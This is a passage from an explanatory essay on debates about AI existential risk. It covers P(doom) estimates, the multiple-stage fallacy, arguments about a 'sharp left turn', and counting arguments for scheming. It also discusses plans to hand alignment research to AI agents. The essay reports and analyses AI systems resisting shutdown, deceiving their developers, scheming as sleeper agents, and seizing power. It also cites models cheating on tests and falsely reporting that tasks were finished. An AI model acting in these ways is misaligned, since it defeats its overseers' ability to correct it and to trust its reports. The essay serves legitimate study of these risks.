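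In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. The note gives only the new total. The changes in the last column would be more than enough to produce it, so he could have reached it without changing his mind much about any single premise.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some pessimists thought 5 percent was far too low and partly blamed the method. Their complaint goes back to August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, in an article that listed six stages of his expected downfall. Trump won the nomination. In *the multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky called the article a clear example of a mistake he had warned about before, in which someone lists many stages that must all go a certain way, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies the probabilities together.

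Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is correct if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having happened, but people find it hard to estimate conditional probabilities. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a forecaster considering a late stage has to imagine a world in which every earlier stage has already happened. Someone judging in 2015 whether Trump could collect delegates in June had to picture a Trump who had been winning since March, and who was therefore a stronger candidate than the one Silver was assessing.

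People who have learned to distrust overconfidence may be especially prone to the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, prediction markets in late March 2016 gave Trump about a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, roughly equivalent to an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 percent chance of then getting through the convention. Without the market to support it, the 90 percent estimate would have sounded rash. But a forecaster who is unwilling to give any stage a probability as high as 90 percent can push the probability of anything towards zero by adding stages.

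Nate Soares applied this to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, pointing out that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain will assign each step a probability of about one half. Six such steps multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6 percent, and three multiply to 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the step-by-step format.

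Soares assigned 85, 95 and 95 percent to the steps of a three-step version of the argument, which multiply to 77 percent. His quick figures for the six-step version multiplied to 69 percent. Splitting the argument more finely therefore lowered his estimate by eight points, even though he was on guard against this effect. This is some evidence for the effect, but it also suggests that the effect explains little of the gap between Carlsmith's 5 percent and Soares's 77. Despite his worries about the format, Soares also took the size of the gap as a sign that he and Carlsmith disagreed substantially about AI. Among other things, Soares expects dangerous abilities to arrive more abruptly and doubts that society would learn from a trillion-dollar accident.

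Soares's better objection was that Carlsmith made catastrophe depend on a chain of conditions, so that humanity survives if any one of them fails. An estimate can equally well make survival depend on several conditions. For example, surviving until 2070 might require at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. Someone who gives these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent gets a 22.5 percent chance of survival, and so a 77.5 percent chance of disaster. Soares didn't endorse the figures, but they look just as modest as Carlsmith's.

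Carlsmith replied that this works only if humanity needs all three, and it might get by without one of them. For instance, a competent research community might solve the problem in fifteen years. He also thought that some claims should be broken into parts and their probabilities multiplied, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. An author has to judge how many separate conditions an argument contains and what would make them come true together. Carlsmith agreed with Soares that a common cause, such as a generally incompetent civilisation, could make several of his premises true at once. But he saw no obvious connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives.

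Presenting the risk in the opposite way, as a single story, probably pushes estimates up. Soares's comments include a scenario in which an AI system makes tiny machines that spread silently into everyone's bloodstream and then kill everybody at the same moment. This takes one sentence to tell and is easy to picture. But the system must have a reason to do this, be able to design the machines, get somebody to make the first ones, and escape notice throughout. Each added detail can only make a story less probable, yet people often find the detailed version more convincing, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The same effect may explain the higher median for loss of control in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

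Carlsmith similarly notes that stating an argument in very few premises may obscure how many conditions it depends on. He had similar doubts about his own picture, because specific visions of the future tend to be wrong. Soares could answer that the tiny machines are only one example, and that a capable enough system would have many other ways to cause a catastrophe. If so, the total risk could be high even if each scenario is unlikely. It therefore matters whether a pessimist is relying on one scenario or on a general reason to expect that some scenario will happen.

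### Whether anyone should use these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore all such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and find that none works for these estimates.

There is no record of events similar to extinction by AI, so researchers can't estimate its probability the way an insurer predicts accidents from the records of similar drivers. The deaths that AI has caused so far don't help much either. The blogger titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that an estimate based on them would probably be very low, but would apply only to present technology. Researchers also have no theory from which to calculate the risk. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate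 the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics.

A forecaster's track record is little help in judging their estimates of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first scored better. Someone who says 1 percent when the true probability is one in a million can therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI catastrophe tend to be too high, partly because worried people are drawn to the subject and partly because a high P(doom) has become a sign of commitment in the AI safety community.

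They are concerned about governments' use of forecasts, because governments must be able to justify costly restrictions to people who disagree. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasting as an academic activity or as a help to private decision makers.

One reader replied that uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and asked how they could be confident of it. They had promised to argue for it in a later essay, but the question is fair, since they have no record of similar cases for this claim either.

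Another reader raised a more serious problem for forecasters by comparing P(doom) with the chance of an asteroid strike. An astronomer can calculate the chance of impact if nobody acts, and a government can then decide whether diverting the asteroid is worth the money. With AI, nobody knows what doing nothing would mean, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them. A P(doom) "without intervention" therefore has no clear meaning, and a government can't use one that includes intervention to work out how much its own efforts would change the risk.

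Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed the essay as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and doesn't require a record of past cases. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign such probabilities to unique events; they deny that the estimates of AI catastrophe are well enough supported to justify a law.

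Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers very lightly. He gives them because they communicate his best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk" and help people find where they disagree. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, written for his report's reviewers, asks for rough probabilities for the same reason. Carlsmith adds that people who care about the future are betting on it through their actions, whether or not they write down the odds.

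Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers communicate well. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who bewildered experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15 percent. But this example seems to support Carlsmith, because if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have learned how much danger she considered compatible with optimism.

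Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would keep the probabilities but ask for more information alongside them. His *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) uses the example of a die with one side that shows a star, two that are blank, and three that nobody has seen. The star side is evidence for a star, the two blank sides are evidence against, and the three unseen sides represent ignorance. Someone who goes only by the visible sides will put the chance of a star at one third, a figure that doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

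Lohn applies this to a study in which a sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. He calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. Suppose both groups give the case for catastrophe a weight of 0.0005, on a scale where the case for, the case against and the unknown add up to 1. If the sceptics give the case against a weight of 0.4995, their probability is 0.0005 divided by 0.5, or 0.1 percent. If the concerned group gives it only 0.0015 and treats the rest as unknown, their probability is 0.0005 divided by 0.002, or 25 percent. The probabilities differ by a factor of 250 even though both groups give the case for catastrophe the same weight.

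He therefore wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that one won't. He admits that experts would be guessing at these answers too, and that the available rules for combining them sometimes give paradoxical results.

The case of equal evidence is also only a mathematical possibility. The concerned group in the study was impressed by the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Lohn infers that the two groups did differ about the evidence and would still have disagreed if asked better questions.

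## Whether good behaviour in present models will carry over to superhuman ones

Much of the disagreement is about what researchers can infer about far more capable models from the behaviour of today's. Optimists take today's good behaviour as a sign that training works. Pessimists expect the same training to fail on a system that far exceeds human ability. The best-known versions of their argument, both from 2022, are Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and Soares's *A central AI alignment problem*.

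Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares thinks alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky believes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would count it as a success if an AI performed some enormous useful task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. Soares calls alignment a normal scientific problem and says he is pessimistic because almost nobody works on the hard parts. Both doubt that methods that succeed on weak systems will keep working on strong ones, where a failure could be fatal.

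### The pessimists' argument

The argument starts with training, which selects for behaviour. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A model will therefore score well whatever inside it produces the right behaviour, and nobody knows a general way to give it a chosen goal or to check that the goal is there.

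Many different goals could produce the right behaviour. If people reward a model for honest answers, it might come to care about honesty, their approval, or something nobody has a word for. These goals lead to the same answers as long as honesty earns approval. Yudkowsky adds that human raters make predictable mistakes, so a model that aims at high ratings will score slightly better than one that aims at what the raters want.

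The pessimists claim that capabilities generalise further than intended goals. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions in every setting, but it does not correct a wrong goal that leads to good behaviour in every case the developers try. Soares pictures general competence as a well that systems slide into, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done. That competence could serve many different goals, and he sees no similar well that would draw a system towards its makers' objectives.

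Soares therefore expects that an AI system will at some point become very capable in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering or psychology, and that its good behaviour won't carry over to those fields. He calls this the "sharp left turn". The gain in capability would come from the kind of general intelligence that people have and chimpanzees lack, and wouldn't require an AI that rewrites itself.

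Most of the wrong goals would be dangerous because having resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Stuart Russell makes this point, known as instrumental convergence, in his passage in the AI Impacts survey. Even an AI whose only goal was to collect unusual prime numbers would have a reason to resist shutdown. Yudkowsky thinks that training such a system to accept shutdown would be like teaching a system that understands arithmetic to say that 222 + 222 = 555. It might learn the exception for the training problems but not apply it to new ones.

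The conclusion needs all of these claims, so a critic has to break only one. Critics have tried at several points.

### The comparison with human evolution

Both authors rely heavily on one example. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors spread their genes, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Our ancestors didn't know this. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which was enough to spread their genes in the surroundings they lived in. Their descendants invented condoms, and didn't adopt genetic fitness as their aim even when they became able to reason about genes.

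Yudkowsky also argues that human behaviour served genetic fitness fairly well through most of the rise of modern humans, even after the introduction of farming, and then stopped doing so during one quick burst of technology. If AI follows the same pattern, he argues, a long record of good behaviour will be little evidence of how it will behave after the next jump in ability.

Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) conservatively assumes that a brain updates twice a second and calculates that it goes through about 1.2 billion learning steps in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes one.

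Humans then made their leap because culture let them pass on some of the vast amount of learning that had previously been lost when they died. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

AI developers spend most of their computing power on training one large model, whereas evolution in effect trained billions of small ones and deleted them. Pope therefore sees no comparable waste in AI development whose removal could suddenly make progress a billion times more efficient. He compares people who fear such a jump to carmakers who worry about explosions because cars explode at a rival company run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps.

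Pope has a separate objection to the part about goals. The comparison treats our ancestors' environment as training and modern life as the test, but he argues that a person born today learns from modern surroundings all her life, so she is a new training run rather than an old system in a new place. The difference between her behaviour and her ancestors' is therefore little evidence of whether a single trained model will change when its circumstances do. Pope's essay won a $50,000 first prize in a contest held by Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

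Pope concludes that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting AI development. Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would also rule out most other comparisons with past cases, since their mechanisms rarely match exactly. A commenter on Pope's essay pointed out that human abilities jumped a second time, with farming and complex societies, and that Pope explained only the first jump. It also isn't obvious that culture was such a new discovery, because many animals learn from their parents.

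These are reasons to keep the example as weak evidence, but Pope seems to have removed most of its value as a forecast. He has weakened the claim it was meant to illustrate less, because Soares's point that competence can serve almost any goal doesn't depend on what happened to apes. The two sides therefore still disagree about whether capabilities generalise further than goals.

Pope accepts that AI could improve very fast in other ways, for instance if AI systems did much of the research on AI, which METR's study of Anthropic suggests has begun. He expects alignment techniques to keep working if that happens. He listed eight of them, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as more efficient ways to train large models, and didn't expect any of the advances to interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. He was more worried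 about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because models get their values mostly from data.

A pessimist could accept what Pope says about all 88 pairs and remain pessimistic, because none of those eleven advances gave a model a realistic chance to overpower its operators. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only when a system has that chance.

### Learning within one lifetime

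The alignment researcher Alex Turner agreed with much of Yudkowsky's list but published his disagreements with several items in January 2023. Yudkowsky treats evolution as the only known case of an outside process producing general intelligence. Turner pointed to another, repeated billions of times, in which the brain's reward system trains a child who grows up with values of her own. These values differ from the reward signal, since most adults care about their friends or their work and not only about the brain chemistry that accompanies pleasure. A crude training signal can therefore produce a mind that cares about things in the outside world, which Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to make an AI do.

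Turner also thought pessimists were applying the wrong test when they said training doesn't make a system pursue its training score, because nobody should want it to. Reward shapes how a system thinks and decides, so a developer can use it to encourage good values without wanting the system to care about reward.

Pope and Nora Belrose, also a machine-learning researcher, made a bolder claim in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. They argued that most people turn out reasonably kind even though parents can influence a child's brain only from outside, with praise, punishment and example. Developers, they said, can do better because they can read every weight in a model and calculate how to change it. They also argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, training would tend to break up the circuits responsible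 for the plan and reuse them to improve performance.

Steven Byrnes, who studies human drives and what they mean for AI, thinks adults are kind mostly because of evolution. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, he argues that children are born with drives that lead them to feel compassion and to want to fit in. He guesses that writing these drives as code would take hundreds of lines, and nobody knows what those lines are. An AI without these drives might learn something quite different from the same upbringing. He also notes that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and her brain won't necessarily erase it.

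Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to learn more like a brain than like a language model. He argues that, if it does, much of the essay's evidence won't apply to it. Belrose disagrees because she thinks the essay's argument holds for almost any system whose developers can directly adjust its internal workings. Byrnes also thinks an AI takeover would still be likely even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people wouldn't use it.

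Children can develop decent values by learning from rewards, but their example doesn't show that this happens by default. Pope and Belrose acknowledge that many people are selfish when they can get away with it. Researchers disagree about how often a system that behaves well in training will have the intended goal rather than one of the many others that would produce the same behaviour.

### Counting arguments

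Some pessimists think they can answer that by comparing the number of goals of each kind. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of the argument: if we draw from a space containing many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X.

Carlsmith used a version of this argument in a later report on scheming, where an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power afterwards. In his version, a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because pretending to be aligned would serve nearly all of them, while a model that behaves well without scheming needs fairly specific goals. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so all else equal we should expect training to produce one.

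Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply a counting argument to a question whose answer is known. Researchers had trained neural networks to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, and the training data contained 992. A function can get all 992 right and give any answers to the rest. The functions that fail on new problems outnumber those that get even half of them right by a factor too large for standard mathematical software to compute. Counting these functions would lead us to expect almost every network to fail on new problems, but the trained networks learned to add.

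Networks that fail in this way exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues made some by rewarding networks for doing badly on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent accuracy on new examples, even though it passed close to many of the bad networks. Training evidently strongly favours some of the networks that fit its data over others, so we can infer very little from the number of networks of each kind.

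Belrose and Pope also doubt that AI systems have inner goals that could be counted. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where the dots are nearly always flies, natural selection doesn't favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope think the question has no precise answer, because a goal is just a description that people give to a pattern of behaviour. In their view, training only has to produce systems that behave well in every situation they are likely to face, not find the one correct goal among countless wrong ones. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

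Pessimists worry about situations that developers can't test in advance, where a model that has behaved well so far might stop doing so. Whether a frog has a goal matters little in practice if someone is about to fill its pond with black pellets, because it will snap at them as it does at flies.

Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said it would be very good news if all the arguments for scheming turned out to be wrong. He preferred a looser version of the counting argument, in which the claim is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and that we know too little about training to dismiss the possibility. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian. If we know nothing about his tastes, it's reasonable to guess that he went to a Chinese one. That guess is still reasonable if we learn that he recently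 played golf in a town with many more cinemas than golf courses. Similarly, Carlsmith thought that counting might work for goals even though it fails for arithmetic.

He also asked which bias in training is supposed to make schemers less likely. Networks that learn to add use the same method on new sums as on old ones, but a schemer is consistent too, because it pursues the same hidden goal before and after release. Hubinger thought the essay made a basic mathematical mistake about simplicity that ruined its whole argument.

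Matthew Barnett, who is fairly optimistic about scheming, agreed that the strict counting argument was very weak but thought 0.1 percent was much too confident an estimate. He thought it more plausible that developers would accidentally reward deception through flaws in the training data or the scoring. Belrose replied that she saw no need to address this without a concrete account of how it might happen.

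Belrose and Pope have shown that nobody should infer a high probability of scheming from a counting argument. This doesn't justify their estimate of 0.1 percent, which would require positive evidence that training avoids schemers as reliably as it avoids networks that can't add. They briefly offered some reasons to expect this, such as networks' tendency to learn functions that change little when their inputs change. One commenter added that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years learning how to train them. Researchers might need similar practice before they could reliably avoid schemers.

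### Whether drives must be designed in

LeCun disputes a different part of the argument, the claim that most wrong goals are dangerous. He holds that evolution gave people the drives to survive and dominate, that intelligence alone doesn't produce them, and that a machine will have them only if somebody designs them in.

Russell answered LeCun in an online debate in 2019 with an example that Yudkowsky also uses. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that the robot would lose this reason once it had delivered the coffee. He also thought only an extremely stupid designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

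Pessimists don't think the safeguards are easy to design. MIRI looked for a mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown, but Yudkowsky reports that MIRI failed to find one. He also argues that developers don't write a model's goals. LeCun's claim fits machines whose designers specify an objective, which is the kind he wants to build, but language models learn from text written by people who want to stay alive, so they may pick up something like a survival drive that nobody intended.

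Byrnes expects some people to deliberately build AI systems that badly want something, because those people hope to win a war, make money or just see what happens. LeCun is probably right that a desire to survive doesn't follow from intelligence. But this would reassure a pessimist only if developers could reliably give capable systems limited goals, and every developer did so.

### Understanding human values and acting on them

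Several of these exchanges depend on whether a language model's understanding of human values is evidence that those values guide its behaviour. This question is a crux, meaning that its answer would change people's minds about the larger dispute.

Soares thinks good behaviour in present models is hardly evidence of how superhuman ones will behave. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, which he wrote after skimming Pope and Belrose's essay, he says nobody disputed that AI would be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. He compares optimists to someone who has trained squirrels to reproduce well and is reassured that they haven't invented birth control. Squirrels aren't clever enough to invent it, so the fact that they haven't is no evidence of what cleverer squirrels would do.

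Soares's earlier essay describes an imaginary company called OpenMind, whose models follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove them from video games and give correct answers to moral dilemmas. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then a model takes the sharp left turn and starts trying to avoid shutdown. Soares expects models to improve on measures of alignment before this happens, and thinks the improvement will create a false sense of security.

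Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the argument, which was about the order in which a model learns things. He argues that human values appear throughout the training data and are easy to represent, so a model can connect them to its decisions early. He therefore expects that, as models become more capable, an aligned one will appear well before one that could destroy civilisation by itself.

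Pessimists answer that other things are just as easy to learn as human values. A model that knows what people value also knows what they will approve of, and approval predicts its training score better because it reflects the raters' mistakes. Pope would need to show that training makes the model base its decisions on what people value rather than on what they will approve of.

His case is stronger for language models than Soares allows. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and it then writes by producing the text it predicts. Byrnes, who is no optimist, observes that such a model has no obvious separation between expecting a word and wanting to say it. If it predicts that a considerate person would answer gently, it will answer gently, without first deciding whether to care. Knowing and caring are much more closely linked in such a model than in a person, who can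 understand what her neighbour wants and ignore it.

The connection may weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results even by means a considerate person would not use. Good behaviour could therefore carry over in a chatbot that imitates people but not in an agent trained mainly to succeed at long tasks. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

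### What would count against each view

Soares anticipated the complaint that his view can't be tested. He said two things could change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence that contradicted his view, or AI systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He couldn't say in advance what the thresholds were, but he hoped to recognise them. He conceded that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because they have already seen most of the early warning signs he expects.

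*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's later book, arguing that it relies on a comparison with evolution and offers no theory that data could refute. The complaint is fair, though a theory can be hard to test and still be true. Pessimists who don't accept good behaviour in weak models as evidence for alignment ought to say which models would be strong enough to count.

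Pope proposed a test that researchers could run immediately. They would pick an alignment technique and a capability advance at random, combine them, and measure whether the technique still worked. Frequent complete failures would count against his view. He made an exception for methods that depend on a model's internal structure, such as mechanistic interpretability, which may need rebuilding for each new type of network. Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 percent is easier to refute, because even one clear case of a model scheming without being trained to would count heavily against it.

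A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* makes another optimistic argument. They expect capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, so that developers can learn from each generation of models and fix what is missing before the next. The commenter admits that this argument could fail if AI systems improve themselves, especially without a human in the loop, and would like to see that banned. Byrnes restated the argument, uncharitably by his own account, as the claim that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet.

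Turner's position in 2026 shows that it is hard to infer a person's overall outlook from their view of these arguments. He thinks technical alignment is going better than expected, which fits his objections to Yudkowsky's list. Yet he puts P(doom) at 25 percent, the same as the median among the safety leaders surveyed that February.

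## Whether mistakes can be found and corrected in time

If developers could build a superhuman system, see where it went wrong and build a better one, it would matter much less whether good behaviour carries over to such systems. People have made most technologies safe in this way. Yudkowsky thinks this won't work for superintelligence, because he expects the first serious failure to kill everyone.

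### The first critical try

Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time people run an AI system that would kill everyone if it were misaligned. Developers can experiment as much as they like on weaker systems beforehand, but they can't correct a fatal mistake with this one. He says nearly all of the danger comes from being unable to correct that mistake. He expects that if people could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed the world, they would work out within a hundred years which ideas were any good.

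Yudkowsky doubts that practice on weaker systems will be enough, partly because some problems may appear late. A system has a reason to deceive its developers only once it understands that they would otherwise change it, and it will succeed only if it is clever enough. He guesses that deception comes about halfway through the order in which these problems appear. If so, around half of them will first appear in systems that may already be hiding things.

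Researchers could try in the laboratory to produce problems that would otherwise appear later. But they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, and the laboratory versions would have to be similar enough to the real ones for the same solutions to work.

Yudkowsky also does not think a careful developer can stop at a weak, safe system. In 2022 he expected that two years after the first company became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. He argued that somebody would therefore have to use an aligned AI for what he calls a pivotal act, a single step big enough to prevent everyone else from building a misaligned one. Any AI capable of that would be dangerous if its makers had failed to align it. In his view, humanity has both a deadline and only one attempt, and either limit alone would threaten its survival.

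### What Christiano grants and what he disputes

Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which opens with 19 points of agreement. He thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in a sudden coup. He also thinks experts may not agree on the danger until it is already large. He expects AI to pass human level without much of a pause, and he sees very little chance that people would keep control of their future if very powerful unaligned systems were running on servers somewhere.

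Christiano also accepts that humanity gets only one critical try. But he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the different claim that researchers can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano thinks they can learn a lot. They have small models that show alignment failures, standards for interpretability that nobody can yet meet, and open theoretical questions, so they can tell whether they are making progress.

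He includes deception among the things researchers can study early. If they fail to solve it, they won't notice the problems it hides, but the deception would have doomed them anyway. If they solve it, they can go on to study the rest. This argument assumes researchers can tell whether they have solved deception, but a system that has learned to deceive better may look just like one that has stopped.

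Christiano's second disagreement is about how suddenly AI will advance. He argues that nothing in foreseeable AI development requires a leap from low to high intelligence, because developers keep training their systems as the systems improve. Developers also reward impressive work, so training should weed out a system that hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to strike. People should see an AI do something slightly less impressive before any AI can design lethal nanotechnology.

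Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. If people were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, and the smartest of the friendly ones carefully ran the breeding throughout, he thinks the process would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities. A commenter who agreed with nearly everything else in his post was quite unsure what such breeding would produce.

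Christiano also expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. At first it can make small contributions by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He argues that people can check its proposals instead of taking them on trust, because in almost every field it is much easier to check a solution than to come up with one.

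Christiano doesn't claim that this solves the problem, since people who can't solve alignment have no obvious reason to assume that AI systems will. He also withdrew one of the original post's stronger claims, that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it needed a superhuman understanding of the world. The same commenter thought obsolescence was a very high bar, and Christiano agreed that people would probably still have something to add.

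The disagreement is largely about whether AI that might help prevent a catastrophe will arrive before AI that can kill everyone. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander expected the helpful AI to come first. He reasoned that a dangerous AI would have to invent its weapons in secret while people tried to catch it, whereas operators would give a helpful one as much computing power and data as they could, and human colleagues to run its experiments. He still put the risk at about 33 percent.

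His main worry was that some helpers might be schemers, which he calls sleeper agents. He imagines an AI that developers train to bake cakes but that wants a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this desire 94 percent, and a crystal that no human wants satisfies it 99.9 percent. A stupid system would start making crystals and its developers would retrain it, but a clever one would bake excellent cakes until nobody could stop it from switching to crystals. If its developers asked it to solve alignment in the meantime, it could give them a wrong solution that was convincing and easy to use.

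### Handing alignment research to AI

In 2022, using AI to do alignment research was mostly speculation, but AI companies now work on it. Models already help build their successors, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether they can speed up alignment research as much as they speed up AI development.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how AI agents might gradually take over alignment research and why this might fail. In this plan, developers first build an agent that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and they confirm that it isn't scheming, that is, pursuing any hidden goal. Many copies of the agent then work with human researchers to align a slightly more capable successor and estimate how likely it is to be scheming. If the risk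 looks low enough, the successor joins the workforce and helps to assess the next agent, and people hand over more of the research with each round.

The plan can succeed only if the first agent is not scheming, each successor is close enough in ability for the current agents to align it, and the estimates are right. If the agents and their human colleagues fail to find a way to align the next system, they will know they have failed and can decide not to use it. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that everyone involved will honestly believe they have succeeded when they haven't.

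This could happen even if no agent is a saboteur, because much of alignment research is hard to check. Judging what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one is much harder than seeing whether a program runs, and developers can't test the answer by giving the strong model a real opportunity to cause a disaster. People often judge such questions wrongly, and agents that learn from human approval will learn to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

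AI agents might also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see the test's purpose. Some models are already unreliable on hard tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

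Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose three tests each have a 10 percent chance of passing a scheming system. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, such a system will pass all three once in a thousand times. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, it will pass once in ten, and a report that treats the tests as independent will understate the chance a hundredfold. Copies of one AI model are more likely to share a mistaken assumption than a varied group of people, because they have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots.

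Christiano answers the worry about checking by pointing to research and development, where somebody eventually uses the product and finds out whether it works. But he had already conceded that people can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they won't learn from ordinary use whether they have solved it. His rule that checking is easier than inventing seems weakest when the thing to be checked is whether an AI is aligned.

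Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't, which again raises the question of how well training generalises. Or they could break difficult judgements into smaller ones that people can make, an approach from the field of scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions of this approach can handle evidence whose errors are connected.

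### Anthropic's test of automated researchers

The best evidence so far on whether AI can help correct alignment failures is from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, one at a time. These included deception, seeking power, and agreeing with users who are wrong. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not use a stronger model's answers as training material, and a monitor checked their code before each run.

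The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between a model's original score and a perfect score. If a model starts at 40 out of 100 and reaches 85, the method has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 percent. They combined the tests for each problem so that a method with no benefit on one test scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

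According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

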